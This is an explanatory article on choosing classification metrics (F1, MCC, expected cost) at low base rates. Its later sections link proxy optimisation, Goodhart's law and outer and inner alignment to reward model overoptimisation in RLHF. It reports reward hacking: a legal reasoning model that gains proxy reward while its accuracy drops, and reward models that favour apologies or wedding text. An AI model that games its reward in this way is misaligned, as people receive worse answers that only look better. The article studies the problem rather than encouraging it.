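### Finding fewer positives as they get rarer

A developer who retunes the threshold for each base rate gets a different classifier each time. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, Holzmann and Klar counted the positives found by the best classifier for MCC and by the best classifier for their modified MCC.

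| Base rate | Positives found, MCC | Negatives flagged, MCC | Positives found, modified MCC | Negatives flagged, modified MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 10.1% | 81% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 58% | 3.6% | 72% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 51% | 2.4% | 68% | 6.3% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.2% | 73% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 32% | 0.6% | 70% | 7.1% |

F1 behaves similarly. By their calculations for the same curves, the best classifier for F1 finds 62% of positives at a base rate of 10%, 32% at 1%, 13% at 0.1% and 5% at 0.01%. As positives become rarer, this share keeps falling towards zero under F1 but levels off under MCC, at about 9% for these curves.

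A formula from Ferrer helps to explain the effect. With u for recall, v for the share of negatives left alone, π for the base rate and g for the share of cases labelled positive:

MCC = (u + v − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (g(1 − g)))

When a classifier labels very few cases positive, g(1 − g) is close to zero and the factor on the right is large. MCC therefore rewards sparing use of the positive label. Holzmann and Klar weaken this reward by adding a constant d:

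Modified MCC = (u + v − 1) × √((d + π(1 − π)) / (d + g(1 − g)))

With d = 0 this is the ordinary MCC, and as d grows it approaches u + v − 1, which ranks classifiers the same way as balanced accuracy. They prove that the best threshold on the density ratio is never above 1 + 1/(2d) when positives make up at most half of the data. The table uses d = 0.1, which makes the limit 6, so a case whose features are more than six times as common among positives as among negatives gets a positive label however rare positives are. Adding a constant to the denominator of F1 has a similar effect.

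The credit data show the same pattern. When Holzmann and Klar discarded four fifths of the positives, the share of positives that gradient boosting found at the best MCC threshold fell from 48% to 12%. With the modified score, it fell from 65% to 55%. The modified score's thresholds were also more stable. In simulations with a base rate of 2.5%, they varied about as much, relative to their size, with 2,000 cases as the MCC thresholds did with 8,000.

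### When missing rare positives is the right choice

Tuning for the modified MCC instead of MCC finds more positives but raises many more false alarms. In 100,000 simulated cases with a base rate of 1%, it finds about 390 more of the 1,000 positives and raises about 6,400 more false alarms, or roughly 17 for each extra positive. Precision falls from 35% to 9%.

That is well worth it if the positives are treatable cancers and each false alarm leads only to a cheap blood test, but it may be a waste if each false alarm sends an engineer to inspect a machine that has no fault. For the same reason, Lombardo and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't be penalized merely for always predicting the majority class.

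A developer who gave each type of error a fixed weight would also find fewer positives as they became rarer. Suppose a missed positive always counts as much as five false alarms. In the bell-curve setting, the classifier with the lowest weighted error then finds 92% of positives at a base rate of 30% but only 31% at 1%, a steeper fall than under MCC. As before, this happens because the same evidence leaves a case less likely to be positive when positives are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a case with a density ratio of 20 has only a 2% chance of being positive, so flagging such cases produces about 50 false alarms for every positive found.

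The falling detection rate therefore doesn't by itself show that F1 and MCC are faulty. It is a good objection when the developer needs to find some minimum share of positives, or when the base rate is an accident of how someone collected the data. Even then, choosing d indirectly sets how many false alarms a missed positive is worth. At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold for the modified MCC was 0.025, which treats a missed positive as worth 39 false alarms, compared with 5 for the ordinary MCC. Holzmann and Klar suggest trying several values of d and comparing the resulting classifiers, but they don't derive d from the harm each error does.

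### The platypus problem

Maximising F1 can also produce far too many positive labels. Lipton and colleagues saw this when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a controlled vocabulary of 26,853 labels. They used linear regression on the words in each title and abstract, and compressed the word data to speed up training and limit overfitting. This compression can erase the signal of very rare words, which may have been the only useful evidence for some rare labels.

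They then chose a threshold for each label to maximise macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores. The model assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.00023, while the threshold for "Humans", which the model could predict well, was 0.458.

This follows from Lipton and colleagues' theorem that a model with no information about a label does best on F1 by assigning the label to everything. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.0005, so all those false tags raised the average over 26,853 labels by about 0.00000002. In a single-label task, anyone would notice such a low F1 and discard the model, but here good scores on other labels hid it. Lipton and colleagues saw no such irregularities when they maximised micro F1, which adds up the counts for all labels before computing a single score, because the false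 tags would have lowered that score.

Macro F1 leaves more room for improvement on rare labels than on common ones, although it is popular because it seems to treat all labels equally. Lipton and colleagues give an example with two labels, one on half of the documents and the other on a tenth. Assigning both labels to every document gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, an average of 0.42. Perfect predictions for the rare label alone would raise the average to 0.83, compared with 0.59 for the common label alone.

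The seemingly opposite failures in the simulation and the tagging case both follow from setting the threshold at half the best F1. An informative model gets a high threshold, which many positives fall below, while an uninformative one gets a threshold so low that every case is classified as positive.

### Should MCC replace F1?

Chicco and Jurman argued in 2020 that all scientific communities should prefer MCC to F1 and accuracy. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they extended the claim to ROC AUC, a popular measure of how well a model ranks cases across all thresholds. Their case against F1 combines several claims, and a reader can accept some without the others.

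They hold that a score should be high only if the classifier does well on both classes. In their main example, 91 of 100 people are sick, and the classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly labels all 9 healthy people sick. Its F1 is 0.95 and its MCC is −0.03. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, add that F1 comes from information retrieval, where nobody counts the millions of irrelevant pages that a search engine correctly leaves out. But a software manager saves testing time on every component that a model correctly labels defect-free.

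This argument is weaker when positives are rare. F1 was misleading in two of Chicco and Jurman's six examples, one with mostly positive cases and one with equal classes. In both examples with rare positives, they judged F1 as informative as MCC. If the healthy minority in the main example were the positive class, F1 would be 0. F1 also reflects true negatives indirectly when it is used to compare classifiers on the same data. The number of negatives is then fixed, so each additional true negative means one fewer false positive, as Lipton and colleagues' account of the confusion matrix implies.

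A clearer advantage of MCC is that random guessing has an expected score of 0 whatever the base rate. The F1 of a coin toss is about 0.5 when half of the cases are positive and 0.02 when 1% are. Yao and Shepperd give an example with 6 true positives, 7 false positives, 4 false negatives and 3 true negatives. Its F1 is 0.52, higher than the 0.50 of a classifier that gets half of each class right, but its MCC is −0.10, which is worse than chance.

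Ferrer disputes the further claim that MCC is a fair summary of overall quality. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases are positive. A classifier that misses 125 positives and raises 125 false alarms has an MCC of 0.50, while one that misses 250 positives and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 0.58. Both make 250 errors and have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. The second scores higher only because its predicted labels are split less evenly between the classes, which Ferrer does not consider a merit in itself. On balanced data, an uneven split is more likely a sign of a badly chosen threshold.

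The choice between F1 and MCC often matters in practice. Yao and Shepperd collected 4,017 comparisons between classifiers from eight studies of software defects, and the two scores ranked the classifiers differently in 23% of them. This happened more often when the classifiers had similar F1 scores, in 34% of comparisons in the third with the smallest differences and 14% in the third with the largest. Such disagreement was only weakly related to class imbalance, and was slightly more frequent on balanced data. Yao and Shepperd call the F1 results in these cases likely to be incorrect, but that assumes MCC is right.

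One of Chicco and Jurman's own results shows how to settle such a disagreement. They trained five kinds of classifier to detect colon cancer from gene activity in 62 patients, 40 of whom had cancer.

| | Recall | Share of healthy people cleared | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

They prefer gradient boosting, which MCC ranks first, because it does reasonably well on both classes. At these rates, among 40 patients with cancer and 22 without, nearest neighbours would miss 2.8 fewer cancers than gradient boosting and raise 3.7 more false alarms. Nearest neighbours is therefore the better choice if a missed cancer is worse than about 1.3 false alarms, as it surely is in most clinics. F1 picks the more useful model here, but only because the relative weight it gives the two errors happens to be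 closer to their real importance.

Recent guides still disagree about MCC. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes it as particularly informative on imbalanced data, and *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing AI models for clinical use, takes a similar view. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against both F1 and MCC and recommends expected cost instead.

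### Expected cost

With n cases, and with one false alarm as the unit of cost, the expected cost per case is:

Expected cost = (c × FN + FP) / n

Ferrer recommends dividing the expected cost by that of whichever trivial rule has the lower cost, labelling everything negative or labelling everything positive. A normalised cost above 1 means the classifier is worse than ignoring the data. Speech-processing researchers have long used expected cost as their standard for tasks such as verifying a speaker's identity. Net benefit, a score used in some medical research, ranks classifiers in the same way as expected cost.

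Suppose a missed positive does as much harm as 50 false alarms. F1 is then a poor measure of the harm caused by the errors of the detector that catches 90% of positives and flags 1% of negatives.

| Base rate | F1 | Cost of detector per 100,000 cases | Cost of best trivial rule | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 250,500 | 50,000 (all positive) | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 1,499 | 5,000 (all negative) | 0.30 |

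At a base rate of 50%, the detector has an excellent F1, but its errors do five times as much harm as labelling everything positive would. A lower threshold would reduce that harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, its F1 is very low, yet its errors do 70% less harm than labelling everything negative would. If a missed positive did only 5 times as much harm as a false alarm, using the detector at that base rate would instead do about twice as much harm as labelling everything negative.

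Calculating expected cost requires a known value of c that is the same for every case. Lombardo and colleagues warn that costs can be hard to estimate and often vary, since losing one customer may hurt a company far more than losing another. They propose weighted accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1 and ranks classifiers exactly as total cost does when c is the same for every case. If c is uncertain, they average the score over a plausible range of values. One can also find the value of c at which two classifiers have the same expected cost, like the 1.3 in the cancer example, and then judge only whether the true value is higher or lower.

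The base rate in the formula should be the one expected in use. If the test data has a different base rate, Ferrer suggests measuring the two error rates on the test data and combining them with the expected base rate.

### Balanced accuracy and precision at fixed recall

Balanced accuracy, the average of u and v, doesn't change with the base rate, so the detector scores 0.945 in every row of the earlier table. Opitz shows that balanced accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would have if all classes were equally common. This property, which macro F1 lacks, makes it convenient for comparing results across datasets.

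The balanced error rate avoids depending on the base rate by making a strong assumption about costs. Ferrer shows that it is an expected cost that weights each error in inverse proportion to its class's frequency. At a base rate of 0.1%, a missed positive therefore counts as much as 999 false alarms. Few applications have costs like that, and even fewer have costs that would change if positives became more common.

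Precision at fixed recall is useful when a rule or contract sets the share of positives that a system must find. The developer sets each classifier's threshold so that recall reaches, for example, 90%, and prefers the classifier with the highest precision there, which on the same data is the one with the fewest false alarms. Because precision depends on the base rate, Holzmann and Klar advise plotting recall against precision for the base rate expected in use, or for several base rates if that rate is uncertain.

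This method assumes that the recall target is right however many false alarms it takes to meet. In the bell-curve setting with a base rate of 1%, reaching a recall of 90% means flagging about 24% of negatives, so precision is under 4%. Each of the last positives found adds about 174 false alarms. A better classifier would add fewer, so a fixed recall target, like F1, implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms that varies with the classifier, though the developer at least chose the target openly. It is also hard to verify that a classifier meets the target when positives are rare, because recall measured on a few dozen positives is imprecise.

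## How this gap relates to optimising a stand-in for an unmeasured goal

Cross-entropy stands in for F1, and F1 stands in for what a bank or hospital wants. Stand-ins are also common outside machine learning, where governments judge schools by test scores and universities judge researchers by citation counts. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

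*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimising a proxy causes its statistical relationship with the goal to collapse. Some disagreements between cross-entropy and F1 fit this definition, but others exist before any optimisation.

### Three gaps between training and what people want

A classifier can do well in training and still disappoint its users because of any of three gaps.

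| Gap | Example with card fraud | Can the developer measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| From loss to score | Cross-entropy improves but F1 gets worse | Yes, on held-out payments |
| From score to goal | F1 improves, but the extra frauds caught are all small | Only with an estimate of the harm each error does |
| From training data to use | The model learned chance patterns, or fraud has since changed | Chance patterns on held-out payments, later changes only by labelling new ones |

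Research on AI safety divides the problem differently, using two terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer alignment means matching the loss function to the goal its designers intend, so it covers the first two gaps. Inner alignment means matching the objective that a trained model itself optimises, if it has one, to the loss function. A failure of inner alignment would show up mainly in the gap from training data to use.

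Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner alignment failure with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the red objects instead. A fraud classifier can fail in a similar way by relying on a feature that was correlated with fraud only in the training data. But inner alignment strictly applies only to models that search among options for one that scores well on an internal objective, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally don't do this. The disagreement between cross-entropy and F1 is therefore part of outer alignment.

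### Which Goodhart effect is it?

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of Goodhart effect. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest proxy value partly selects for lucky noise. Suppose the true F1 scores of a run's checkpoints vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a small validation set adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.04. If both follow bell curves, the share of a checkpoint's lead that is real is, on average:

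0.02² / (0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.2

A checkpoint with a validation F1 of 0.60 should then have a true F1 of about 0.52. This is the same winner's curse that affects tuned thresholds: the chosen score is inflated, but a higher validation score still means a higher expected true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula to argue that such noise cannot by itself make performance on the goal fall.

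Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values of a proxy breaks down at extreme ones, as can happen with training loss. Early in training, F1 usually rises as the loss falls, but once the model separates its training data, the loss can fall towards zero just because the predicted probabilities become more extreme. By contrast, expected loss on new cases can rank imperfect models differently from F1, but the theorems on plug-in rules show that a model with the lowest possible expected loss also reaches the best F1 once the developer tunes the threshold.

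In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher alters grades without teaching. Cross-entropy and F1 usually move together because both depend on how well the model separates the classes, but multiplying all the logits by a constant changes only the cross-entropy. Of the four kinds of Goodhart, this one best describes sharpening. Unlike altering grades, though, multiplying the logits by a well-chosen constant makes the probabilities more useful.

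The adversarial kind needs another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. No such agent is involved when a classifier trains on old payments. Thieves may later learn which payments the bank flags and change their methods, but that belongs to the gap between the training data and the data the classifier sees in use.

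Model C had the lower loss and model A the better F1, and the term misweighting describes this better than any of the four. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses it for cases where a proxy and a goal reward the same things but give them different relative importance. Cross-entropy and F1 both reward separating positives from negatives, but cross-entropy gives much more weight to the many easy negatives, a difference that optimisation exposes but doesn't cause.

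### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Gao and colleagues suggest viewing overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on new data. A developer who wants correct labels for future cases cannot train on those cases, so they minimise a substitute loss on a substitute dataset. At first the goal improves along with the proxy because the two overlap. Once the model has learned what they share, it can improve the proxy further only by fitting peculiarities of the training set. The goal then stops improving and often gets worse. Similarly, a school can raise its test scores by drilling old exam questions until its pupils learn less of the subject.

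If the comparison holds, remedies for overfitting might also work outside machine learning. Developers stop training when the validation loss rises, penalise large weights, add noise, or collect data that better match the conditions of use. An institution could similarly stop pursuing a target when an independent measure gets worse.

The main objection is that more data reduces overfitting but need not reduce a mismatch between loss and score. Suppose the 100 payments in the earlier example become 100 million, with the same proportions. A model that can use only one question still gets a lower cross-entropy with the online question and a better F1 with the size question. With so much data there are no accidental patterns left to fit, and stopping early doesn't change which question has the lower loss.

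The two mismatches can work in opposite directions. Late in training, the image network of Guo and colleagues overfitted as measured by the loss it was trained on, while its decisions kept improving. One can fairly say that the argument always involved two substitutes, a loss and a dataset, but more data of the same kind improves only the dataset. A substitute loss needs a different remedy, such as a tuned threshold or a more flexible model.

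### When a proxy leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study incomplete proxies. In their model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but the machine's proxy includes only some of the attributes. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, assuming each attribute has a minimum of 0.

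| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy improves at every step, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

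They also prove that utility can fall below any given level under two conditions. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact (closed and bounded). Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because, when the minimums aren't low, maximising the proxy may still leave people better off. In the example, a system that starts with all four attributes at 3 goes from a utility of 12 to 14.1. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when utility has such a limit.

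Neth gives a simpler condition under which maximising the proxy must leave utility lower than it started. Some attribute the proxy omits must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the current state. The first row of the table meets this condition, since utility can't exceed 17.3 once diversity is 0.

This model is mainly relevant to the gap between score and goal. F1 doesn't account for the size of each fraud, so a classifier that catches nine frauds of $20 instead of one of $5,000 has a better F1 but loses the bank an extra $4,820. The model explains little of the gap between loss and score, because cross-entropy takes account of every case that F1 counts.

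As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy as conditions change. They prove that the process reaches the best state if the proxy always contains the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, and the machine holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its current importance, which would leave them little need for a proxy.

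### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones earn high reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric reason why training on a proxy reward can first help and then hurt. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a region with flat sides.

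A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Suppose the true reward is 2x − y and the proxy is 2x + y, where x cannot exceed 2 and y cannot exceed 3. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path reaches the limit on x | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

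The angle between the two rewards is 53 degrees, so at first a step that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. Once x reaches its limit, the only way to raise the proxy is to raise y, which lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward fell after some point in 19.3% of 30,400 trials, and was less likely to fall when the angle was small.

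They also derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example, sin θ is 0.8 and the initial rate is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The rate drops to 1 when the path turns, so training stops there, at the highest true reward on the path. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

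A proxy that differs only slightly from the real goal can still lead to very poor results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for reaching a means to its real goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state with little reward. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays at the means and never reaches the goal.

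### How rare, large errors can undo selection

Another line of theory starts from the size of the proxy's errors. Let the proxy be U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The simplest form of optimisation keeps only outcomes with U above a threshold, then raises the threshold.

The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are light-tailed if their frequency drops very fast with size, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it drops more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the error is independent of the true value, V. They prove that if the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a much heavier tail than V, the expected V eventually returns to its value without selection.

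A rough approximation of a heavy-tailed error gives the same pattern. Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 100 in the remaining case.

| Keep cases with a proxy above | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

At a threshold of 4, nearly all the remaining cases have ordinary true values and unusually large errors. Kwa and colleagues call the extreme result "catastrophic Goodhart", although it leaves people no worse off than if they hadn't optimised.

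The independence assumption is a serious weakness. People usually pick a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, so its errors tend to be larger in unfamiliar ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which its failure limits what selection can achieve. Suppose V again follows a bell curve, and the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is exactly 0 otherwise. The proxy is unbiased, its errors are light-tailed, and it measures the best outcomes exactly. Yet almost every very high proxy value comes from that middle range of V, so strong selection cannot raise the average V above about 1. If the error had standard deviation 2 everywhere, the average would grow without limit as selection became stronger.

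El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the proxy's error are independent. They found that if both follow bell curves, correlated or not, and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy still raises the goal without limit. In another example, heavy-tailed errors tend to be large where the goal is small, and optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in that example, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't show how much optimisation is safe.

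These limits matter little when choosing a checkpoint by held-out F1, because F1 lies between 0 and 1 and even a rare, extreme error cannot push a checkpoint's score above 1.

### When a language model optimises a reward model

The best-studied case of over-optimisation in language models begins with a binary classifier trained on cross-entropy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. If it gives the two answers rewards R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is:

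p = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

This is the sigmoid function applied to the difference in rewards. The developer then trains a language model to write answers with a high reward.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models to measure the effect of continued optimisation against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90% of these labels. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the score from the gold model first rose and then fell.

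One method they tested, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The gold score followed a simple curve:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the benefit falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

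They think the fall is mainly extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher even when they are already too long. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. Held-out cross-entropy therefore seems to give developers some indication of how far they can trust a reward model.

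Developers often collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with small open models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank each round, especially when they pooled the preference data from all rounds. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

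The problem has also appeared in recent reasoning models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. The table shows three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

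*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports another reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an older story from OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment. The model then steered its text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

### Where the comparison breaks down

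The most important difference is that a developer can compute F1 on held-out data. If F1 falls along with cross-entropy, the developer can see this, look for the cause and choose another checkpoint or threshold. Repeatedly using the same validation set to make these choices adds some regressional error, but the developer can detect it with a fresh set of labelled cases.

No such check is possible when the goal is unmeasured. Neth considers a cautious strategy of stopping whenever the true value starts to fall, but notes that it requires people to know whether things are getting better or worse. The experiments with reward models avoid this difficulty by treating a larger model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot capture another mismatch, between the labels people give and what they really want. OpenAI's article on measuring Goodhart's law likewise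 sets aside the possibility that human preferences themselves are a poor measure.

Another difference is that a classifier does not exploit an evaluator when it sharpens its probabilities. Its loss is an exact formula applied to true labels, and its outputs cannot change those labels or the cases it has to classify. A reward model, by contrast, is a learned estimate with its own errors, and it scores answers that the language model produces. Training therefore moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, which are often unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

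Cross-entropy also has a guarantee that most proxies lack. Because it is a proper scoring rule, the probabilities that minimise its expected value can be used to optimise any of the usual scores. Nobody has a comparable proof that the answer a reward model scores highest is the one people would want.

### Is the small case a useful guide?

One view is that ordinary failures of metrics are a good way to learn about AI. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses real-world case studies in this way to show how Goodhart's law works. A classifier is an even clearer case study, because the developer can measure both the proxy and the score and test each link between them separately. It shows that a proxy can mislead without any bad intention or clever strategy, and that the right remedy depends on the cause. It can also correct plausible assumptions. In the chest X-ray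 experiments of Autor and colleagues, for example, ordinary training with a later adjustment worked better than training on a loss that matched the goal.

The opposing view is that people would draw the wrong lesson from the small case because it is too easy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. Held-out cases usually come from the same population as the training data, so evaluating a classifier is mostly interpolation. Someone who knew proxies only from this setting might expect a quick fix, like a new threshold, for every bad proxy. The example can also cause needless alarm if people treat each disagreement between loss and F1 as a small instance of an AI system pursuing the wrong goal.

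The first view is more convincing for the gap between loss and score, and the second for the gap between score and goal. Experience with classifiers supports checking a second measure and asking which cases caused an improvement, but it gives little evidence about what happens when no second measure exists. Researchers can study that situation indirectly by choosing a goal that is difficult but possible to measure, and hiding it until the end from the people who train and select the model.
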